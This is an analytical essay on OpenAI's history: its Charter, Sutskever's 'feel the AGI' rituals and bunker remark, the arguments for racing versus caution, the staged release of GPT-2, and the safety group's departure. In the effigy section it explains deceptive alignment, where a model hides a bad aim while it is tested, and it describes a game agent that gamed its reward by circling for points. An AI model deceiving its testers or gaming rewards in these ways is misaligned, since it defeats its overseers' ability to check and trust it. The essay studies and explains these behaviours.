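OpenAI differs from companies like Amazon because its mission depends on a contested forecast. An Amazon employee can put customers first without believing any particular forecast. At OpenAI, doubters would have been useful for checking plans that assumed AGI would arrive by a certain date, but a company that hires believers and promotes them partly for absorbing the mission will have few doubters.

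A better defence is that a written text binds leaders as well as staff. If everyone knows the Charter, anyone can point out when the chief executive breaks it. The level 7 entry on the ladder made this part of the job.

In June 2019, Amodei discovered that Microsoft had a veto over the kind of merger that the Charter's stop-and-assist clause might require. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled in the New Yorker's account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. He confronted Altman, who denied that the veto provision existed, so Amodei pointed to the text and read it aloud.

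If Amodei's version is roughly right, the Charter helped him. He knew from it which clause to protect, and he could object on the company's own terms instead of only saying that he disliked the contract. But it didn't give him a way to stop the deal, which Microsoft and OpenAI announced the next month. OpenAI had no procedure for employees to report a breach of the Charter to anyone with power over Altman, short of going to the board. Amodei also noticed the provision only because he was senior enough to read the contract. Secrecy made this kind of objection almost impossible for a level 3 engineer, who was supposed to have internalised the Charter but couldn't see the documents that might violate it.

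Former employees had somewhat more success years later, after they took the argument outside the company. In 2025 a group of them joined academics and others in signing Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. They cited the Charter and Brockman's statement that "the true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity", whoever builds it. They addressed the letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states and, unlike the staff, could block the plan.

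OpenAI announced that May, after talks with both attorneys general's offices, that the nonprofit would stay in control. In its November update on the final terms, Not For Private Gain reported that the stop-and-assist commitment, which would have lapsed by default under the earlier proposal, had survived along with the rest of the Charter. It also reported that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern any AGI that is developed. The letter alone can't explain the outcome, since the attorneys general had their own legal duties and Musk was suing at the same time. Still, the Charter's commitments lasted longest where officials outside the company had the power to insist on them.

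OpenAI's leaders can also write a new text. In *Their principles*, a critical commentary on the list that Altman published in April 2026, caput counts 12 mentions of AGI in the 2018 Charter and two in the new principles. In 2019 everyone at level 7 of the ladder was responsible for improving the Charter, whereas the 2026 principles came out under Altman's name alone. The Fletcher School, citing the newsletter Platformer, reports that OpenAI has also disbanded its "mission alignment" team, set up in 2024 to keep the company's work and culture in line with the mission.

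## What were the "feel the AGI" chant and the burned effigy, and what did they mean?

Between the autumn of 2022 and the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly led staff in chanting "feel the AGI", burned a wooden figure representing a dangerous AI, and told new researchers that the company would build a bunker. Journalists have treated these episodes as the clearest sign of what belief in AGI was like inside the company, and several have called them religious. The events probably happened, but only a few people have described them, and their accounts disagree about dates, places and tone.

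### The slogan

Hao and Warzel wrote about the slogan in The Atlantic in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Three employees who had worked with Sutskever told them that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader as he came to expect AGI soon. His constant refrain was "feel the AGI", which the reporters explained as referring to the idea that OpenAI was about to reach its goal. Staff made a "Feel the AGI" reaction emoji for Slack, the company's chat program.

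The emoji is the best evidence that the phrase caught on beyond Sutskever, because his colleagues chose to make and use it. It is hard to tell from the emoji what they meant, because people click a reaction to agree, congratulate or tease, and they are likely to tease a chief scientist who keeps repeating a slogan. The wording also sounds like "Feel the Bern", from Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, although nobody has documented a connection.

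Sutskever gave something like an explanation in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in practice it was "very hard to feel the AGI", and compared this to talking about being old and frail. People can discuss it and try to imagine it, but then they return to a life where they aren't frail. He thought many of the problems around AGI came from this failure to imagine it.

On that account, the slogan is closer to an exercise than a boast. A researcher can agree that AGI will probably arrive within ten years and still plan the next product and career move as if it won't. Somebody who felt it would plan differently. A chief scientist could reasonably want this from his staff. But he was speaking at least two years after the events and from a different company, and he may have given the phrase a more careful meaning than it had when he repeated it in the office.

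### The chant

Hao and Warzel reported that Sutskever led employees in chanting the slogan "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, held at the California Academy of Sciences, a museum in San Francisco. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks earlier, and it was already far more successful than the company had expected.

Other writers have put the chant elsewhere. A New Yorker review placed it at a retreat. Will Douglas Heaven wrote in a 2025 MIT Technology Review feature, quoted by Machine Learning Times, that Sutskever "is said to have led chants" at team meetings. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes him leading them "around the office".

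Sutskever may have led the chant in all four places, since he repeated the phrase so often. But Heaven hedged his version, and the party is the only setting reported with a year and a building. The later writers may have confused the phrase Sutskever used constantly with the chant he led once, both of which appear in the Atlantic article. A chant at ordinary team meetings would be stranger than one at a party, because companies often cheer for themselves at a party after a good year, whereas a chant at meetings would be a regular ritual that staff could hardly avoid.

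### The job interviews

Sutskever also asked "Do you feel the AGI?" in job interviews, according to *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, a video about the November 2023 boardroom crisis. The narrator linked the claim to Adam Roberts, a researcher who ended up at Google DeepMind. If the story is right, Roberts is the only named witness to any of these episodes.

The narrator did not give the year of the interview, the tone of the question or the answer Sutskever hoped for. The question makes more sense as a way to start a conversation about what the candidate expected AI to do and how soon than as a test of belief, since anyone who wanted the job would say yes.

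Another candidate, who interviewed for a recruiting job in October 2021 and accepted the offer, reported a more ordinary question in Glassdoor's *Member of Recruiting Staff Interview* (2022). The candidate said that OpenAI asked about the biggest challenges in making sure that AGI is safe and benefits everyone. That question also assumes that AGI is coming, but it asks the candidate to discuss a problem, not a feeling. Each question comes from only one interview, which is too little to show what OpenAI usually asked.

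The slogan remained in use after Sutskever left the company. Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team with him, used it in his farewell post in May 2024. In February 2025 Altman wrote on X that trying the new model GPT-4.5 had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for testers than he had expected. By then the phrase could simply mean that a model was impressive.

### The effigy

Hao and Warzel also reported that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy from a local artist and set it on fire at an off-site meeting of OpenAI's leaders. Business Insider noted when it repeated the story that their sources were two people familiar with the event. Those two people may not have been there themselves.

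In the Atlantic article, the effigy stood for an "unaligned" AI, and burning it symbolised OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. In Hao's fuller description in "Empire of AI", the figure represented an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be aligned, but then found to be deceitful. Sutskever's message was that OpenAI would then have a duty to destroy it.

The second version is more specific and refers to a problem that safety researchers had been discussing for several years. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they approve of, but they can't directly check what the model is aiming for. Suppose a model ends up with some other aim and understands that it is in training. The developers will notice and retrain it if it acts on that aim, but if it behaves well, they will leave the aim alone and eventually release the model. A capable model with a bad aim could therefore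 behave just like a good one while anybody was checking. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this problem in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment.

A developer in that position couldn't rely on good test results. The first warning might be small and ambiguous, such as one odd answer in thousands. By then the company would have spent a fortune on the model, its investors would be waiting, and the model would appear to work, so the company's leaders would have strong reasons to explain the warning away. Through his ceremony, Sutskever had them picture that decision before they had any money or pride at stake. The Charter's stop-and-assist clause is also a promise made in advance.

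Everyone at the fire already knew that the effigy stood for a deceptive model. In a real case, the hard part would be finding out that the model was lying, which the ceremony did not address. A real model would also be harder to get rid of than a wooden figure, because staff can copy its files, thieves can steal them, and a company that destroyed one model could train another. The ceremony expressed a willingness to act but left open who would decide and on what evidence. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if its risk remained "critical" after safeguards. That is a milder commitment than destroying the model, but it comes with a threshold and a process.

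### When it burned

The reports give two dates for the burning. Hao and Warzel placed it at a leadership off-site "this year", meaning 2023. In her book, Hao put it in September 2022 at Tenaya Lodge, a resort hotel near Yosemite National Park. Both dates come from Hao. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) noted that her research for the book also informed the Atlantic article.

Hao may have corrected the date, or Sutskever may have burned an effigy more than once. Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned summary of a podcast she recorded that March, describes him staging ceremonies at company "retreats", in the plural, and some readers of the book have understood it to describe two burnings. For a single date, the book's account is better because it came later and gives a month and a place.

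The date of the burning changes how Sutskever's views appear to have developed. A chapter on the website of Manning, a publisher of technical books, treats his unusual rituals, along with his later safety work and warnings, as signs of a shift from optimism about the technology to urgent caution. A 2023 burning would fit that account, because he would have celebrated AGI at the party in December 2022 and, within months, burned an effigy of it and talked about a bunker. But the book's date puts the burning about three months before the party. In that case, he warned the leaders that OpenAI might have to destroy an AGI and soon afterwards cheered for its arrival. He was excited and afraid at the same time, and the change was mostly in how much of his working week he spent on safety.

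September 2022 was also a sensible time for such a warning. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the month before and had not yet released ChatGPT. The leaders at the off-site had better reasons than most people to think that powerful AI was close, and they would have to decide whether to switch a model off.

### The bunker

In the summer of 2023, Sutskever began a sentence to a group of new researchers with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what he meant. He replied that OpenAI was definitely going to build a bunker before it released AGI, because governments around the world would want such a powerful technology and the core scientists would need protection. He added that going into the bunker would be optional.

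A researcher who was in the meeting described this exchange to Hao. The Atlantic printed it in May 2025 in an extract from her book, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the passage at length. Two other sources told Hao that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker. He declined to comment, according to The Atlantic.

His explanation was about governments. Fortune (2025) highlighted this in its coverage of the extract, though its headline, like many others, was about a doomsday bunker. A bunker would be little use against an AI that far exceeded human ability and tried to get in, but it might help for a while against spies, soldiers or rioters.

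His worry followed from the founders' old fear of an "AGI dictatorship". If AGI lets its owner rule, other people will try to take it, and the scientists who can build it become targets. Altman's early comparison with the Manhattan Project fits this worry, since the US government kept many of that project's scientists in a guarded town in New Mexico.

The bunker is the least convincing part of the idea. A private company could not hold out for long against a government determined to get in, and a government on its side would have better places to put the scientists. Nobody has reported a site or a budget. Sutskever may have meant the bunker as a figure of speech for much tighter security, or he may have intended to build one but never worked out the details.

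Retellings have made the scene seem more dramatic and better confirmed than it was. Noor Al-Sibai wrote in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* that Sutskever made the remark matter-of-factly and that two other attendees confirmed it. In Hao's account, the two other sources confirmed that he had a habit of mentioning a bunker, but they did not necessarily attend that meeting. Vice's *OpenAI Co-Founder Wanted a Doomsday Bunker in Case AGI Caused the Rapture* says he "casually declared" the plan and then tried to smooth over how "bonkers" he had sounded. Neither writer was in the room. Sutskever could have been serious, or he could have been enjoying his audience's reaction.

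### How many people have described this

Apart from the interview question, nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from Hao. Three employees described Sutskever as a spiritual leader, two people described the effigy, and three described the bunker talk, one of whom was at the meeting. These could be anywhere from three to eight different people. Readers can't tell how many because Hao kept her sources anonymous to protect them.

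The record also contains few events: one dated chant, one or two burnings, one meeting about a bunker and one job interview, all within a few years and all centred on Sutskever. Hundreds of people worked at OpenAI in this period, and many of them must have been at the party. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI seems to have disputed the stories in public, and the details have mostly held up as Hao has gone back to them. The record is good evidence that Sutskever did these things, but weak evidence of what the rest of the staff thought of them.

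This matters because writers have offered at least four explanations, and each depends on what the participants were thinking.

### Was it religious?

Hao is the best-known advocate of the religious explanation. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of "Empire of AI", she describes two camps in and around OpenAI. The "Doomers" wanted to slow AI down because it might kill everyone, and the "Boomers" wanted to speed it up. She argues that both were "preaching from the same bible", whether they threatened hell or promised heaven. Both treated AGI as close to inevitable and claimed the moral authority to keep its development in their own hands.

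The people Karen Hao interviewed gave her reasons for this language. The researcher who described the bunker meeting also told her that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that building AGI would bring about "literally a rapture". Hao told TechCrunch, in an interview reposted as *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, that some people's voices shook "from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI". According to the narrator of *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, an OpenAI employee also used religious language when defending Sutskever's motives in November 2023, writing of his sense of a near-sacred mandate to avoid doom.

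Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion, also noticed the resemblance. He told Heaven that there was magical thinking in the popular imagination around AGI, and that it connected to the religious ideas in today's conspiracy theories (quoted in HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue*, 2025). In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), Heaven went further and called a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality".

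Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. "Rapture" is the researcher's word for what Sutskever believed, and nobody has quoted Sutskever using it. Hao's phrase "cultlike fervor" appears in the same chapter, but it describes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many of OpenAI's safety researchers supported. Readers who cite the phrase as Hao calling OpenAI a cult have misread it. Intelligibberish reported that employees' voices were "quivering with fear" as they described their colleagues' beliefs, whereas in the TechCrunch interview the shaking voices belonged to the believers. Both accounts may be accurate, but if some staff were frightened by what others believed, the company did not all share one belief.

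The religious reading explains the ceremonies well. Sutskever could have used a written policy to tell OpenAI's leaders to shut down a dangerous model, but he chose to burn a carved figure in front of them, much as religious groups have burned false idols for thousands of years. The reading also explains how he could be full of both hope and dread about AGI.

The religious comparison is a weaker fit for what Sutskever said. His plan would have let scientists hide from governments underground if they chose to, whereas the Christian rapture carries the faithful up to heaven. He also made dated predictions, such as those in his 2017 emails, and later changed his mind in public about whether scaling would be enough. Religious people can revise their other opinions too, but a belief that someone keeps adjusting to experimental results is not protected from evidence as the comparison suggests.

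The word "cult" fits the company even less well. Cult members usually defer to their leader, but most of OpenAI's staff opposed Sutskever, who had led the chant, when he and the rest of the board removed Altman. They threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and one OpenAI research scientist wrote that Sutskever did not care about safety or humanity.

A review of Hao's *Empire of AI* on the minor site Prometheus Root makes a more basic objection, that she never takes AGI seriously as a possibility and that this distorts her account. The objection is a good one. If a technology that could transform or end civilisation is a few years away, strong emotion is a proportionate response, and it would be strange for a chief scientist to feel nothing. Religious language doesn't show that a group is a cult either, since some of the physicists who watched the first atomic test also used it.

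So the disagreement depends partly on a forecast about AGI that nobody can check by studying Sutskever's behaviour. Hao could be right that the staff believed religiously even if AGI arrives soon, because people can believe true things fervently. Fervour becomes a problem if it stops people from noticing evidence against the belief. The effigy counts somewhat against the argument that this happened at OpenAI, because the lesson of the ceremony was to distrust a machine that seemed to be everything the staff had hoped for.

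### Was it a way to manage staff?

In a 2013 blog post, Altman quoted a saying that the most successful people create religions. He added that the best founders set out to create something closer to a religion than a company, and eventually find that a company is the easiest way to do it. Hao put the saying at the front of "Empire of AI". In her TechCrunch interview, she argued that every empire has a belief system that drives it and justifies its expansion, and that at today's AI companies the belief is in AGI.

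On this reading, OpenAI's leaders encouraged the fervour because it kept people loyal and hard-working. OpenAI did hire people who believed in AGI, and it had tied part of their pay to its Charter. A job interview question about feeling the AGI would fit this pattern. Companies have also long used group cheering to manage staff. IBM once had a company songbook, and Walmart staff have a cheer that spells out the company's name, so a chant at a holiday party is unremarkable by comparison.

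But no published account describes Altman or anyone else in management asking for the chant, the effigy or the bunker speech. Sutskever was behind all three, and the staff made the emoji themselves. The effigy would also have been an odd way to make employees compliant, because its message was that they should be ready to destroy the company's most valuable product, and telling new recruits that they may have to live in a bunker is not an obvious way to retain them.

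A mission can also turn staff against management. According to Big Think's introduction to Hao's account of the 2023 crisis, nobody contested OpenAI's founding goal, but the two sides disagreed about how to reach it. If so, devotion to AGI didn't make people particularly loyal to Altman, because his opponents were just as devoted. Of the people in these stories, Sutskever was the most fervent believer, and he voted to fire Altman.

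A narrower version is more plausible. Sutskever had a department to motivate, and he wanted his colleagues to take AGI as seriously as he did. The slogan and the ceremony were probably deliberate but not cynical attempts to persuade them.

### Was it publicity?

Some critics think that talk of an all-powerful AI mainly serves to sell AI. Discussing the 2023 crisis, Tech Policy Press called the story of a possible breakthrough a "marketing boost" that made OpenAI's products seem both powerful and fearsome. *The AGI Mythology*, from the New York research institute AI Now, argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Investors and customers may conclude that a machine its inventors fear must be good, whether or not anybody meant them to.

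This is a fair description of the effect but a poor explanation of these events. The effigy burned at a private meeting, Sutskever mentioned the bunker to new staff, and the chant took place at the company's own party. The public learned of them from anonymous sources who spoke to a reporter OpenAI had been trying to keep at a distance since 2020. A company that wanted the publicity would not have waited for leaks. When the stories came out, they mostly made Sutskever look eccentric at a time when customers and investors wanted reassurance about who was running OpenAI.

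The slogan later became useful for marketing, when Altman applied it to a model that OpenAI was about to release. That use is easier to explain as publicity than the chant is.

It also seems unlikely that Sutskever exaggerated the danger for commercial gain, because he would have had to fake fear in private with colleagues for months or years, then turn to safety work that brought in no customers. Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised his doctorate and is one of the founders of modern AI, told Hao that Sutskever believed AGI was imminent. Few other statements about Sutskever's beliefs come from a named person who knew him well, and Hinton had no stake in OpenAI's sales.

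### Was it a joke?

The remaining possibility is that the staff were having fun and the humor was lost in the reporting. OpenAI people did have a playful side, as the robot hand at Brockman's wedding and the machine-learning jokes suggest. Making an emoji is light-hearted, and a campfire is an ordinary part of a company retreat at a mountain hotel, where burning a wooden villain would not seem out of place. "Of course, it's going to be optional" also sounds like a dry joke.

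This is hard to judge from written accounts. A chant that everyone at the party found silly will look sinister in an article about a boardroom coup, particularly next to the words "spiritual leader". Writers have added their own tone, as with the "casually declared" bunker. Sources who had grown worried about Sutskever by the time they spoke to Hao may also have remembered earlier events as more ominous than they seemed at the time.

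No named participant seems to have publicly described the chant or the burning as a joke, and in the published accounts the anonymous ones mostly sound uneasy. People who found the party funny and then forgot about it had little reason to call a reporter, so their absence from the record doesn't prove that they didn't exist. Still, the case for playfulness depends on circumstantial evidence, while at least some witnesses support the case for seriousness.

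Joking also doesn't explain the preparation. Sutskever had to think of the effigy, commission it from an artist and bring it to the off-site, and he gave the burning a specific meaning that matched a real concern in safety research. The researcher who heard the bunker remark interrupted him because it didn't sound like a joke, and others said he mentioned the bunker often. Even if he was partly joking, he repeated the remark for months and spent much of that time worrying about its subject, so he probably believed a good part of it.

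People can joke about a belief and still hold it, though. Those with an unusual belief often express it half in jest, because that lets them say it aloud without asking everyone present to agree. A colleague who shouted the slogan at the party could mean it completely, mean it a little, or just be copying the chief scientist. Staff could use the emoji with any of these attitudes too. This range of attitudes is probably the best explanation for most of the staff. For Sutskever, the effigy and the bunker suggest sincere belief with a taste for theatre, and Hao's religious comparison fits him better than it fits the company.

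## Why did the same belief lead some staff to race and others to urge caution?

In January 2018, Brockman sent Musk a three-year plan for OpenAI. He wanted custom chips, a huge data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020. In the same email, which OpenAI published during the lawsuit, he wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that the company would not destroy the world in a last-minute race. He called this a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan of people who preferred living under communism to fighting a nuclear war.

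Brockman apparently saw no conflict between the two parts of his plan. By the end of 2020, some of his most senior colleagues had left, although they were as sure as he was that AGI was coming.

### The argument for racing

The founders never set out the argument for racing in one place, but their emails contain all of its steps:

1. AGI is coming soon.
2. Somebody will build it, whatever OpenAI does.
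3. Whoever builds it first will set the conditions for everyone else.
4. OpenAI is more careful than its rivals.
5. So OpenAI must stay ahead.

**AGI is coming soon.** Brockman told Musk in the same email that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He was reporting on his fundraising. Two years later, in the vote that Hao reported, half the lab still did not bet on AGI within 15 years. Even a modest chance of AGI within a decade is worth preparing for, but racing makes sense only if the date is close. A laboratory that was a year ahead in 2018 would gain little from its lead if AGI arrived in 2060.

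Altman's first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, started from the premise that somebody would build AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. According to Hao's "Empire of AI", Brockman told her four years later that progress in AI was bigger than OpenAI and that the company's strategy was to keep up with it.

This step wrongly treats the rest of the field as fixed. A new laboratory with famous researchers and a billion dollars in pledges changes what its competitors do, and its published results show them which methods work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, gave the best reply in an email to Musk in January 2018. He wrote that other people could re-implement any published algorithm almost immediately, so progress depended mainly on computing power and data. On that view, if OpenAI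 had not existed, somebody else would have made the same advances a little later. But a cautious researcher would want that delay if it meant a few more years to work on safety.

**The first builder sets the conditions.** Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that with enough money they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". His list of requirements included an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

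The same step was behind the founders' quarrel over shares that summer. In August, Brockman and Sutskever told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that they had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, according to her notes in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In September they wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk had argued that they could always leave, but they replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. They also admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because doing so had seemed "so hubristic".

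A dictatorship of this kind requires a large and lasting lead. In early 2016, somebody sent Musk an article warning that open-source AI would be dangerous in a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so quickly that nobody else can catch up. If AI improves gradually, the first builder leads for perhaps some months before rivals copy the work. Brockman assumed something like the gradual case in March 2016, when he drafted an answer for Wired suggesting that many AI agents of similar ability could keep one bad actor in check. By the summer of 2017, he and Sutskever were planning for a single winner.

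Staff who urged caution could reply that nobody knows in advance how fast the takeoff will be, and that a mistake about it might be impossible to undo. This is a good reason to worry about anyone who builds AGI first, including OpenAI.

One argument for racing was that OpenAI was more careful than its rivals. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was "uniquely" on a path to solving safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Safety was still unsolved in 2021 and remains so. Every laboratory can also believe that it is the careful one, and OpenAI's founders had doubts about each other. In the letter about dictatorship, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

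Their defence was that safety would depend more on structure than on anybody's character, because a nonprofit board and a written charter would stop any founder from doing as he liked. This is a better argument, but it holds only as long as the structure does, and OpenAI's leaders have since changed that structure more than once.

**So OpenAI must stay ahead.** Somebody could accept everything so far and still reject this conclusion, because racing may itself make AGI more dangerous. Suppose that an AGI built by OpenAI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and one built by a rival has a 20% chance. If racing raises OpenAI's chance of being first from 30% to 50%, the total risk falls from 17% to 15%. The saving is the gain in OpenAI's chance of winning multiplied by the difference in risk:

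(0.5 − 0.3) × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.02

If the race also makes every laboratory hurry, and this adds three percentage points to the danger whoever wins, the total rises to 18% and OpenAI would have done better not to race. The real numbers are unknown, but in their emails the founders wrote mostly about the first effect and little about the second.

Those who favor racing can reply that only a laboratory with a lead has time to stop and test its system. This works only if the leader eventually uses that time for safety, which is easy to promise but always tempting to put off until the lead is bigger.

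### The argument for caution

The cautious staff started from the same forecast. Brockman and Sutskever had linked belief in AGI to concern for safety in 2017, when they criticised AI experts who dismissed safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Researchers who expect AGI in ten years, rather than in 2100, can't leave its dangers to somebody else and have limited time to address them.

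Staff who urged caution drew a different conclusion from the same belief. They argued that nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If a system with the wrong goals became powerful enough, it would endanger everyone, so it would hardly matter who had built it. Time is therefore the scarce resource. A laboratory should put its best people on safety research, hold back powerful models until it understands them, and avoid doing anything that makes other laboratories hurry.

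OpenAI's founders had some of these ideas from the start. In June 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement". That November he planned to add a bylaw requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and to mention it in researchers' employment contracts. In January 2018, when OpenAI was considering raising money by selling a new digital currency, Altman consulted some of the safety team, reported "a lot of concerns" to Musk, and said the whole staff should have a chance to weigh in early. Musk opposed the sale too, because he thought it would ruin OpenAI's credibility, and the company dropped it.

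Some safety problems were already visible in small systems, which partly answers the objection that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing what it will look like. In 2016, Amodei and Clark described an OpenAI program that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game. It never finished the race, because it could score more points by driving in circles and hitting the same targets. The programmers had rewarded it for its score, but they wanted it to win. A more capable system could make the same kind of mistake with much worse results.

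The objection that safety researchers need access to the strongest models is harder to answer. OpenAI made roughly this argument in the Charter's section on technical leadership. Researchers could study a powerful model without the company rushing to sell it, but somebody has to pay for the model first. In practice that meant investors such as Microsoft, and investors eventually want a product.

Caution by a single company may also achieve nothing. If OpenAI slows down and a careless rival does not, the rival builds AGI first and the world is worse off. A cautious employee would have to argue that the leader has more influence over the pace than anyone else, so its delay gives the others less reason to hurry. In 2018 nobody had any evidence about whether rivals would slow down.

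The arguments for racing and for caution differ mostly over which danger is worse. Someone who fears above all that the wrong person will control AGI has a reason to go faster, while someone who fears more that nobody will be able to control it has a reason to slow down. Believing that AGI is near makes both fears more urgent, so it did not settle the disagreement. Many people at OpenAI had both fears, and Brockman expressed both in one email.

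### The clause that was meant to satisfy both sides

Amodei has said that he began drafting a charter in early 2018 and spent weeks persuading Altman and Brockman to include the stop-and-assist clause. He wanted a clear statement of what OpenAI would and would not do. By the following year, he led the safety team.

The clause let OpenAI race to build AGI but committed it to stop if a careful rival got close first. This accommodated both the staff who wanted to lead and those who feared a race.

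The promise is very hard to trigger, partly because OpenAI decides whether its conditions have been met. In 2018 the most likely candidate was DeepMind, whose head the founders had named as a possible dictator. Rivals also hide their progress, so OpenAI might not learn that one of them was close to AGI.

OpenAI promised to stop competing and start assisting if another project comes close to AGI "before we do". This wording doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop if it is level with another laboratory, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Sutskever's own theory made a close finish likely, because if AGI depends mainly on hardware, several rich companies will get near it at about the same time. The clause gives no guidance on which of them OpenAI should then assist.

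OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the condition. The most obvious example today of a project that calls itself safety-conscious is Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, says he fought for the clause.

### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI tried caution on a small scale. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages. The model could write a page of coherent text on a familiar subject about half the time, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news articles, impersonation, abuse and spam.

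These were ordinary harms that had little to do with AGI, but OpenAI connected the decision to its Charter, quoting the Charter's prediction that safety concerns would make it publish less. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that fewer would do so at first, and that the field would have time to discuss what to do.

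OpenAI then released the model in stages. The February version was about 8% of the full size. In May it published one roughly a quarter of the full size and gave larger versions to selected partners for study. It released a half-size version in August and the full model in November. According to a white paper quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, the researchers wanted time for risk analysis and meant to use what they learned from smaller models when deciding about larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) also recommended that laboratories coordinate better on what to publish.

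By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing how the model could be used for spam and phishing, but no code or actual cases. Staff who thought the worries were overblown could take this as proof that OpenAI had withheld a harmless model for nine months, while those who favoured caution could say that a successful precaution would produce the same result. The evidence couldn't settle the disagreement, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

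The experiment was more informative about delay. Several outsiders reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced on Twitter that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI's policy. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and later became a prominent campaigner against the race to build superintelligence. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of the full-size model, so OpenAI's restraint had delayed its public release by about six months. This gives some support to the racers' claim that somebody else will always build it, although the delay also gave Leahy time to change his mind.

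Clark, the policy director, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was partly a way to prepare for AGI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that it needed so much fanfare. It was a fairly undemanding rehearsal, because OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, and holding the model back cost it no revenue and brought it a lot of attention. Withholding something that customers were waiting to pay for would have been a real test. In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a paid service that ran on its own computers, so it could cut off abusers and make money without publishing the model. Keeping the model secret now suited both safety and business, so it was no longer easy to tell which was the reason.

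With GPT-2, too, the same people raced and urged caution. Sutskever, Clark, Amodei and Amodei's sister Daniela were among the seven people who wrote the February post, which announced OpenAI's largest language model yet and explained why the public could not have it. Within two years Clark and both Amodeis had left OpenAI.

### The safety group leaves

Amodei's distrust began before the Microsoft deal. In notes he kept over several years, he complained of "a rotating set of schemes to raise money", and by 2018 he was openly questioning the founders' motives. Some researchers also disliked working under Brockman, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with AGI.

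Amodei had helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates and was not against taking Microsoft's money. But many people on his safety team had feared that Microsoft would insert terms that overrode OpenAI's commitments, and Amodei thought the merger veto proved them right. Altman says he does not remember Amodei confronting him about it.

Relations got worse. According to Amodei's notes, some months later Altman called in Amodei and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, and told them that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying it. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". The notes give only one side, but they show what Amodei was angry about. They are mostly about whether he could believe what Altman told him, and much less about how fast to build AGI.

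In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were leaving for a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. They founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders included Kaplan, lead author on the scaling laws paper, and Tom Brown, lead author on the GPT-3 paper, so the people who left over safety had made much of the technical case for building bigger models.

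Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that his group had left OpenAI over how to build and commercialise AI, and over whether the company's leaders were sincere and trustworthy. He denied that they had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they opposed commercialisation, noting that they had built GPT-3 and that he had been involved in selling it. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

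In "Empire of AI", Hao accepts that the split was partly about safety but thinks it was also about power, since Amodei wanted AI to develop under his own control and according to his own values. She argues that Anthropic ended up differing from OpenAI in style but not in substance, because it pursued scale just as hard.

Anthropic's reasoning gives her some support. It has said that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This is the 2017 argument for racing, except that OpenAI is now one of the rivals. Amodei's account doesn't contradict her much either. If the dispute was mainly about whom to trust, the two companies could have very similar strategies while each believing it would be dangerous for the other to win.

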